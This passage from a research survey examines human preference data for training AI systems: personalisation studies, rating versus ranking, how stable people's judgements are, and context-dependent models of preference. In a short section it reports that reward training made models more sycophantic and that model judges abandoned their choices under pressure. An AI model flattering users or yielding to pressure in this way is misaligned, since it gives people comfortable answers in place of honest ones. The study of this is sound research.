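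Averaging could produce the same pattern. Other people's judgements of a model are averaged over many raters and conversations, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the composites predicted new perceptions poorly (correlations between 0.01 and 0.12). Priorities may match averaged perceptions better because the averages are more reliable, not because they are closer to what people mean by the words. The composites could have helped separate these two explanations, but their results did not differ clearly from those of either of the other measures. The judgements also covered only the answers people had rated highest, which may have made some models look better than they were.

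The fourth explanation is that the weight people give an attribute changes with the request, so one number per attribute can't describe it. The changes with topic and prompt length support this, as does a model that split the variation in each weight into a part that stayed with the person and a part that changed between conversations. For response length, the two parts were equal, each with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average weight of 0.23 (in units of each person's own spread of ratings). If the stable part follows a normal curve, about 9% of people consistently mark longer answers down. For relevance to the prompt, almost all the variation was between conversations rather than between people, so asking people how much they value relevance in general would not help much in predicting their ratings.

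### Predicting the next choice

Even a real difference between people is useful for personalisation only if a system can estimate it. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A model with the same weights for everyone was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding information about the person changed this as follows:

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
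|---|---|
| Comments on length and formatting in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, combined with others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| The person's own feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct pair in 770. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that used no information about individuals raised accuracy by 1.11 points, or one more correct pair in 90.

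The small gains don't rule out stable differences between people, because there was little data on each person. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, with at most four ratings in each opening turn. When the researchers split each person's conversations randomly in half and estimated the person's weights separately from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). The correlation was at most 0.04 even in simulations where people had stable differences of the fitted size. A system would need many more ratings per person, or more informative ones, to learn individual weights. Using each person's own feature weights slightly improved predictions of their ratings, but not of which answer would win.

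### Personal training and personal taste

*PRISM-X* tested the same problem directly with people. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants to talk to four versions of the language model Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version. The second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had similar training plus a small set of learned numbers representing the individual user. The fourth received a description of the user in its instructions, based either on demographics alone or on demographics and a summary of what the person had said and rated in PRISM.

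When people saw one response from each of the four models, they picked the personally trained model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model 5.8 points above the standard one on a 100-point scale, and the shared model 4.3 points above it. So most of the benefit came from other people's ratings, perhaps partly because the shared model had learned to treat different requests differently. If people who ask a certain kind of question mostly want the same kind of answer, a model can adapt to them without knowing who they are.

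Length explains much of the poor result for written descriptions, which weakens it as evidence against using stated preferences. The responses based on those descriptions were the shortest, and each extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the penalty in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The descriptions were not out of date either, since 92% of people agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

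People also rewarded sycophancy, meaning flattery and easy agreement, though few would list it as a priority. At equal length, conversations that an AI grader scored as more sycophantic got higher ratings, and training on PRISM had made the models more sycophantic. A reward model can learn this preference from ratings even if every rater would have asked for honesty.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' stated preferences with their choices. Sixty people answered questions about their reading habits, then chose the one they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy. The best method that used the survey answers reached about 62% for the same readers and 63% for new ones. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences were of limited use, perhaps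 because the questions missed what mattered, because there were too few readers, or because the answers conflicted with the choices.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers tested the model that scored 75.8% after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best score on the test passages. With only 10 pairs to predict, the best of ten independent sets of coin flips would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler model of each reader's choices, which involved no such selection, reached about 62%, the same as the best method based on the survey. The survey method started from weights common to all readers, and without a test of those weights alone, nobody can tell how much the survey answers added.

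A reader's training may matter more than their stated taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimates how much weight each reader of a set of stories gives to different features, then sorts the readers into two groups by those weights. General readers mostly fell into one group and literary critics and experts into the other.

### Ratings and rankings

PRISM collected ratings, but most reward models are trained on comparisons. The experiments on gambles and road safety described earlier suggest that people could weigh the same qualities differently in the two formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early study comparing the two formats for AI responses. Annotators either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or said which of two was better, with ties allowed. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, the two formats disagreed in almost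 60% of 500 cases.

That figure mostly reflects ties. In 45% of cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of cases, or about a third of those in which neither produced a tie. Disagreement between people can also explain much of the mismatch between formats. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, ratings and rankings agreed about 63% of the time. By the same rule, one person's ranking agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, even though they all used the same format.

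Results after training give better evidence of a format effect. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and another on its rankings. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and people compared the picks with a reference system's responses. When people judged by ranking, picks from the model trained on rankings won 45.1% of the time, and picks from the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people judged by rating, the model trained on ratings was ahead by less than a percentage point. With 553 test questions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

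Annotators also saw responses alone when rating and in pairs when ranking, so seeing the options together could matter more than the scale, as with Hsee's job candidates. *PRISM-X* comes closer to isolating the scale, because the same people rated and ranked the same four conversations. Their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Ratings agreed slightly more often (72.3%) with the most that people said they would pay for each model. But the model people spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time. People may write more because they are interested or because the model has misunderstood them.

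### Instructions and interfaces

Newer datasets often combine feedback formats. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each response separately on factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side for overall preference. Separate scores suit attributes that work as thresholds, because an unsafe response can fail however pleasant it is to read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike, with reasons, before choosing a response. The highlights show which parts of a response a person noticed, which the choice alone does not. Highlighting may also change the choice, because annotators will have the faults they just marked in mind when they compare the responses.

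Annotation instructions can directly set how much each quality counts. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had to penalise answers in the wrong language and check whether computer code had enough comments. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators judged answers to programming questions on behalf of a described user and were instructed not to use correctness as the criterion. A reward model trained on these judgements without the instructions would learn that correctness doesn't matter to programmers. The number of ties also depends on the guidelines. In the study of highlighted passages, annotators were told to use ties "very, very rarely", whereas people declared a tie in 31% of the rankings that Bansal and colleagues collected.

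Some studies keep the responses fixed and change one thing about the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, shows people the same pairs with and without a label that marks the advertising. Within each condition, random halves of the annotations gave almost identical overall results (reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966). The label could still have an effect, because a group can have one stable preference with it and another without it. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) varies the question instead. Its 100 annotators saw pairs of answers, one AI-generated and one from a real online platform, and said which seemed more human and which they preferred. The study counts how often the majority gave different answers to the two questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) varies the help that annotators get, comparing no help with three ways of showing them labels suggested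 by a language model. In one of these, the suggestions are already highlighted on the form, so agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing.

Layout affects people's rankings less than those of the language models sometimes used in their place. In *PRISM-X*, people ranked the model in the first position as best 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time when it played the participants and held the conversations itself.

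Lambert still lists several open questions about preference data, including how interfaces, workplaces and repetitive labelling affect it, and whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Common ways of cleaning the data make these questions harder to answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests models only on pairs where someone called one response "much better", because people often changed their minds about the "slightly better" ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collects three to five judgements of each pair and keeps the three that agree most. This removes careless judgements, but it can also remove the only evidence that the user's situation mattered, for example if one annotator imagined a user in a hurry and the others imagined a student.

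## How stable the same person's judgments are over time

Asking people to make the same judgement again can show whether it reflects anything lasting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with decisions that should invite careful thought. People read about two hypothetical patients who needed a kidney and chose which should get the only one available. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

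Each session had 60 comparisons, and people took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. About 800 others passed the checks but dropped out before finishing three sessions, so the sample probably over-represents conscientious people.

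### Stable answers and stable models

Keswani and colleagues used two measures of stability. One, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match their more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times and patient B twice scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

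These figures are lower than the chance that two answers will differ. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 0.66 over six showings, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

Model stability compares whole sessions. The researchers fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons:

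model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Neither measure alone can show that a person's weights changed. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person with fixed weights also gives the least consistent answers on close comparisons. The leisurely reader in the first section, for example, picks the thorough answer only 80% of the time, even though their weights stay the same. Noisy answers also make the fitted weights less certain, so two models of an unchanged person can disagree. This may partly explain why people with unstable answers tended to have unstable models too (a correlation of 0.65).

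The timing of the sessions gives better evidence that judgments changed. Models from sessions further apart were less similar, whereas pure noise would make models from sessions a week apart as similar as those from sessions two days apart. The correlation between time gap and similarity was only −0.12, however, so the average drift over these few days was small.

### Simplification and random variation

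Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on each of the two measures. Of the 404 people, 147 were high on both, 153 were low on both, and 104 were high on one and low on the other.

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features from the start, and over time they put more and more weight on the one that mattered most to them. Someone might start by considering dependants, waiting time and years of life gained, and end up deciding mostly by years of life gained.

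People who were unstable on both measures used the most features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. They also decided faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the people unstable on both measures chose more randomly, perhaps because their attention changed, or that they treated each case separately and didn't try to be consistent.

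People may simplify their rules because they are tired, or because they are working out what they care about. Ordinary tiredness should wear off in the two days between sessions, so a simpler rule that lasts into the next session is more likely to come from learning, or from boredom with the task. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, but the answer affects whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later judgements, which a later section discusses.

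Instability also made people harder to predict. A Bradley-Terry network trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 was less accurate for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict answers a person gives at random.

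### Repeated judgements of AI responses

There is less evidence about judgements of AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. That is the rate to expect if people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, as they did in the harder kidney comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where people had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". Twenty-nine comparisons are too few to distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

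Some judgements are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Judgements of similarity probably depend less than preferences on what a person wants at the time. Although each person's ratings were stable, different people agreed only modestly about whether two responses meant the same thing.

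Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before combining their answers. They sort annotations into four types:

| Type | What it is | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no preference, given to complete the task | It changes when the same item comes up again, with no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
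| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | It changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A result of careless reading or a fault in the task | It changes with the order of the options, or gives a high score to an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
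| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one | It is consistent over time, across wordings and across related items | Use it for training |

Consistency checks don't show whether annotators interpret a criterion the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while judging different things. Discovering this would require interviews or comparisons between groups.

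The researchers applied their scheme to PRISM, the dataset described in the previous section. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

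These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the search picked out only inconsistent ratings. The label also depends on the researchers failing to think of a preference that would explain the scores. One possible explanation for the greeting's scores is that PRISM showed several opening replies together, so a plain greeting could score well beside poor replies and badly beside a warmer one. Some of the cases may not be retests. Later in a conversation, people compared two answers from the same model, and if those were identical, both scores could come from the same moment.

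### The 18.6% finding

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They considered three pairs of requests to be paraphrases. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both requests were for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated one request 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings of those two requests also differed, by 15 points. One mentioned rapidly increasing reactivity and the other maximising power, so people may have had a reason to consider the first more dangerous.

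The best-known result of the study is that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers calculated consistency separately for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

This measure captures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, not whether they repeat their judgements. Someone who gives a harmless question about privacy a 10 and a request for help with stalking a 95 looks inconsistent because they noticed the difference, while someone who gives every question about privacy a 90 looks perfectly consistent. Filtering by this measure could therefore favour people who apply a blanket rule over people who make careful distinctions. The more consistent half of the annotators did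 rate requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average.

Whether the filter keeps the more or the less consistent annotators also matters less than the headline result suggests. In simulations with panels of five annotators, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half judged them, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. With such small panels, some borderline prompts would probably change label with any half of the annotators. The result is good evidence that harm labels depend on who judges, but weak evidence that the excluded people had no preferences. Models personalised to individual annotators predicted the *PluriHarms* ratings better than models of the consensus did, which suggests that the differences between people weren't just noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

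Inconsistent answers don't prove that a person has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time can have a weak preference worth learning. That person will give the same answer on two occasions 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who has no preference and picks at random, so a single retest hardly distinguishes them.

### Choices that people fail to recognise

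In choice-blindness experiments, people make a choice and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the option they rejected. Wu (2026) tried this with AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and had to explain ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the page showed only the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

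Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. People noticed 13% of swaps at the time in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, and between a third and a half in a study of moral attitudes.

The explanations people wrote are more revealing than the detection rate:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
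| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

When people gave specific reasons without objecting, the reasons fitted their real choice more often than the swapped one, which is hard to explain if they had no preference to begin with. Some may have been writing from memory and barely looking at the page. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 9% rate of objecting probably understates how many noticed.

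The experiment also did not test whether people would make the same choice again when shown both responses, which Wu lists as future work. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one next time. Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but that figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation.

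Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges by calmly telling them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models had an easier task than the people, because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer was a choice without reasons. Models gave way far more often when the experimenter openly disagreed with their choice and urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models with usable data. Replacing human annotators with models therefore doesn't make judgements independent of how the question is put.

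In a third experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores eliminated almost everything both models had learned. People waver most on close pairs, but an annotator who wavered would still label many of them correctly, whereas the experiment reversed them all.

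### Preferences that settle and weights that fade

Unstable judgments can become more stable with practice. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes an experiment in which 39 students chose from sets of three microwave ovens 12 times, then rated all the ovens. The researchers counted a violation whenever a student had chosen an oven that they later rated below another in the same set. Violations fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six. Students also decided faster and became more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them.

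Even the later choices were far from settled, since random choices would produce violations about 67% of the time. The students also made the later choices closer in time to the ratings, so these choices might have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences were only drifting.

People can become more confident in their preferences without becoming more consistent. In another experiment, students chose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Those who had practised on easy choices, where one noise was clearly better, felt surer of their later preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but were no more consistent. An annotator's confidence may likewise depend partly on how easy the first few examples were.

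Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish settling on a preference from acquiring a taste, as many people do when they start with light, sweet beers and later come to like bitter ones. Early choices are a rough guide to the weights a person will end up with if the preference is still settling, but if the person's taste is changing, those choices may have accurately reflected weights the person no longer has.

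Other changes in weights don't last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to choose between two imaginary jobs. One offered a better salary and more holiday, the other a shorter commute and a private office. Students rated these features before they knew about the jobs, just after choosing and a week later. Just after choosing, they rated the good features of their chosen job as more desirable and its bad features as less undesirable than they had before. A week later, the ratings were back to about where they had started.

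The students also rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 8. Before choosing, they gave an average rating of 5.7 both to the attributes on which the job they later chose was better and to those on which it was worse. Just after the choice, they rated the first group 1.3 points higher than the second, and a week later 0.4 points higher. The shift in importance ratings therefore seems to have faded less completely than the shift in desirability ratings, although with so few students the difference may be chance.

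In a second experiment, with 82 students and an extra pair of jobs, desirability ratings returned to their starting level within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. In the fourth, students who had chosen the better-paid job still rated its features more favourably. In both experiments, the shift in ratings generally strengthened a leaning students already had.

These findings are compatible with Hoeffler and Ariely's. Simon and colleagues suggest that choices have more lasting effects when the attributes are new to the person, as they would be for a first-time parent buying a pushchair. When the attributes are familiar, people may exaggerate a difference only until they have made up their minds. They may therefore answer a repeated question differently ten minutes after a related choice than they would the following week.

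### Bringing the context back

Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions without deliberately recreating the circumstances in which people had first answered them. A better test would alternate between two contexts, asking the same question several times in each. A shift that depends on context should appear whenever that context returns and disappear when it ends. A lasting change of mind would persist in both contexts, the after-effects of a recent decision would fade in both, and noise would follow no pattern.

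A test of whether someone's judgments are stable has to take context into account. The reader who prefers the thorough answer 80% of the time at leisure, but 10% of the time on a railway platform, is an example. Two answers given at leisure will match 68% of the time, and two given on the platform will match 82% of the time, for an average of 75%. One answer from each setting will match only 26% of the time. If researchers don't record the setting, and both settings are equally likely each time, the reader's answers will match about 50% of the time, the same rate as coin tosses. A filter that removes inconsistent people would then discard this reader, who has a strong preference in each setting.

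An AI system shouldn't necessarily follow a shift in a person's priorities just because it recurs, since someone who is tired every evening may make the same careless choice every evening.

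## Models whose attribute weights depend on context or goal

The weighted sum can represent the reader who wants thorough answers at leisure and brief ones on a railway platform if its weights depend on the context c:

U(x given c) = Σ wₖ(c)xₖ

In the linear context logit described earlier, the context c was the set of options on offer, but c could also be the topic, the time of day or the website. If the data include c, learning the weights is fairly simple. The learner can fit separate weights for each context or, when there are many contexts, a function that turns a description of the context into weights.

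The job is harder when c is a goal that nobody wrote down. The learner then has to work out the goals and the weights together, treating each choice as an average over the possible goals z:

P(choice) = Σ P(z) × P(choice given z)

If the two settings are equally likely, the reader has a 45% chance of picking the thorough answer (80% at leisure and 10% on the platform). If the reader picks it, the probability that they are at leisure rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the setting has a 90% chance of staying the same for the next question, the reader then has a 67% chance of picking the thorough answer again. Had they picked the brief answer first, the chance of picking the thorough one next would have been 27%. The order of the choices is therefore informative, as long as a goal usually lasts for more than one choice.

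### Recorded contexts: PrefPalette

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) learns context-dependent weights from votes on Reddit, a discussion site whose communities have their own topics and manners. Given a post and two comments on it, the model predicts which comment got more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Nine of its 19 attributes concern style and manners, such as verbosity, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and stimulation.

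Reddit comments come without scores for these attributes, so the researchers generated training data. They took 100 comments from each of 680 communities and had a large language model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite each one at five levels of an attribute, for example from very unsupportive to very supportive. The rewrites kept the basic message and the other attributes as close to the original as possible. This produced 340,000 rewrites per attribute.

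For each attribute, they then trained a much smaller language model to score the higher-level rewrite in each pair above the other, using the logistic loss that is used to train reward models. Nobody had to label the pairs, because the instruction to the large model already determined which rewrite should be more supportive. The weakness is that the small model learns supportiveness as the large model writes it, which may differ from what a community considers supportive.

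The third step combines the attributes. The preference model turns the post and a comment into a list of numbers, h. It compares h with the internal representation hₖ from each attribute predictor, and gives the attribute a relevance score eₖ. The attention weights are

αₖ = e^(eₖ) / Σⱼ e^(eⱼ)

so they are all positive and add up to 1. The model adds the weighted sum Σ αₖhₖ, scaled by a learned constant, to h, and a final linear layer turns the result into one score for the comment.

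Finally, the researchers trained the model to work without the predictors by randomly leaving out the attribute information, more and more often, until it was missing 80% of the time. This pushes the model to learn what the predictors had supplied, so that it can score new comments without running 19 extra models.

The attention weights differ slightly from the formula's wₖ(c). They can't be negative, so a large weight on sarcasm could mean that a community either enjoys or punishes sarcasm. They depend on the comment as well as the post, so two comments on the same post can get different weights. A model running without the predictors doesn't compute attention weights, so they can't directly explain its scores.

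### What the Reddit test found

Li and colleagues tested the model on 45 communities, with these average results:

| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A prompt, without training on the votes | 57.9% |
| Dialog-RPT | Posts and comments | 80.9% |
| ValueScope | Posts, comments and timing | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette-Score | The above, with attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
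| PrefPalette | The above, with attention to the predictors' representations | 84.9% |

The paper reports a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, from 57.9% to 84.9% accuracy. Most of that gap isn't due to attributes, since Dialog-RPT closes 23 of the 27 points just by learning from votes. ValueScope is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 1.2 points, or about one more correct pair in 83.

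In an ablation test, which removes parts of a model to see what they contribute, accuracy was 83.7% with no attributes, 84.5% with the nine style and manners attributes, 84.4% with the ten values, and 84.9% with all 19. The two groups seem to supply much the same information. Some communities gained more than others. In r/humor, the style and manners attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, while the values raised it only to 88.6%.

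None of these figures isolates the benefit of letting weights change with context. The researchers credit the context-sensitive weighting for PrefPalette's lead over PrefPalette-Score, but the two also differ in how they represent the attributes. Testing a version of PrefPalette with fixed weights and the same internal representations would separate the two explanations.

The learned weights are mostly what a Reddit user would expect. Verbosity had its greatest influence in r/AskHistorians, where people want long, researched answers, and sarcasm had its greatest influence in r/MaliciousCompliance. But the underlying relationships can be weak, as with the correlation between verbosity and votes, which was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The weights can also easily be overinterpreted. The paper explains a correct prediction in r/confession by the model's emphasis on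 empathy and supportiveness, but the top three attributes the paper lists for that community are stimulation, directness and hedonism.

The model was trained on votes from 2022, and its accuracy fell by more than 15 points, to 69.3%, on votes from January 2023. ValueScope fell to 68.0% and Dialog-RPT to 56.2%. The attributes improved accuracy a little, but by far less than the model lost on the newer votes.

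These differences between communities don't show that any one person's weights shift. Historians may like long answers everywhere, just as people who enjoy insults may enjoy them everywhere. To tell whether weights shift, researchers would need votes by the same people in several communities, but the study uses only each comment's vote total.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of preference. Li and colleagues chose them because people who know they are being studied may give respectable answers, such as recommending a nature documentary when they would rather watch *Love Island*. Votes avoid some of that pressure, but a comment's score seems to depend partly on when it appeared. Adding timing information improved accuracy by 2.8 points, more than twice as much as all 19 attributes did. The researchers also warn that votes may reflect local popularity more than what is good or desirable.

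### Shared meanings and personal weights

If a person starts preferring different answers, they may have changed how much they care about helpfulness or what they count as helpful. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, keep these apart by assuming that everyone in a society agrees on what each value means, and that only the weights vary with the person and the context. In their notation, person j's score for option e in context c is

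Aⱼ(c, e) = Wⱼ(c) · G(e)

G(e) is the grounding, a list of scores for how well the option serves each value. For a driving route, the score for ecology might be an estimate of carbon emissions based on the route's length and average speed. Wⱼ(c) is the person's list of weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

In an example from the 2026 paper discussed below, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as sustainability still takes the motorway, because it saves so much fuel. The driver chooses the city route only if efficiency has more than about 73% of the weight. Someone might give efficiency 50% on a leisure trip and 80% on the way to a meeting, and so choose different routes without changing their idea of what makes a route efficient or sustainable.

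Learning has two levels. At the first, experts compare options on one value at a time, saying for example which of two routes is more ecological, and the learner fits G to their answers. At the second, the learner fits each person's weights to their overall preferences in recorded contexts, while keeping G accurate. In practice, the learner can minimise the sum of the two errors, with a factor that sets how much the experts' comparisons count.

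The researchers also want to limit how many contexts can have their own weights. If time of day is part of the context, an unrestricted model could assign a driver different priorities at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest grouping similar contexts or using explicit rules, such as one set of weights for business trips and another for leisure.

The proposal includes no data or results. It also depends heavily on the shared grounding. If "comfort" means a smooth road to a commuter and a scenic one to a tourist, the model can only represent that difference in meaning as a change in weights.

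In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which each agent's weights are fixed. All the agents were simulated, so the researchers knew the true weights. In one test, firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even at great risk). In the other, drivers balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency as they crossed a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai.

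The learner first fitted the meaning of each value to 10,000 comparisons for firefighting and 7,000 for driving. Each comparison included the size of the difference as well as the winner, because the size is needed to learn how much comfort makes up for a given loss of efficiency. With each of several sets of weights, the learned meanings correctly ordered more than 98% of new pairs in firefighting and all of them in driving.

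To find an agent's weights, the learner adjusted them until a simulated agent using them took the same actions in the same situations as often as the original. It recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. For the drivers, it matched the chosen routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
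| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can produce the same routes. The learned weights still ordered 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. But weights fitted separately for weekdays and weekends could differ by this much even if the driver's priorities stayed the same.

The conditions also made learning easier, because the learner had each agent's exact action probabilities. A real system would have to estimate them from a limited number of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent weights to future work, giving the example of a driver who usually favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

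### Inferring goals from behaviour

The search for the drivers' weights is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent moves between states, such as the junctions of a maze, and a reward function r gives each state or action a value. Since an action may pay off only later, the learner works with Q(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards. It usually assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability

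π(a given s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry rule applied to Q. The learner then looks for a reward function that makes the observed actions probable.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the reward can change over time, this ambiguity can arise at every time step. A learner could explain any behaviour by giving the agent a new goal at each step. The models below avoid this by limiting the number of goals and making assumptions about how the agent moves between them.

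Most of the evidence comes from mice. For *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), researchers let two groups of ten mice wander through a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at the end of one passage, while the other group was not short of water. Mice are a useful test case because nobody can ask them what they want, but a learning method that works for thirst in mice may not work for human priorities.

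### Weights that change smoothly

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the reward is a mixture of a few goal maps:

r(s, t) = Σ αₖ(t)uₖ(s)

Here uₖ(s) is the reward that map k assigns to location s, and αₖ(t) is the weight on that map at time t. A water map might put all its reward at the water port, and a home map might put it all at the entrance. This is the same weighted sum, with time as the context, but the learner has to discover the attributes as well as the weights.

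Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change, so large jumps are unlikely. Using a few maps also greatly reduces the number of unknowns. In a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, a separate reward for every square at every step would require 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights require 150.

The learner begins with random maps and weights. It holds the weights constant and adjusts the maps to make the observed movements more probable. Then it holds the maps constant and adjusts the weights, with a penalty for abrupt changes, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The researchers chose the number of maps by testing predictions on runs they had held back from training.

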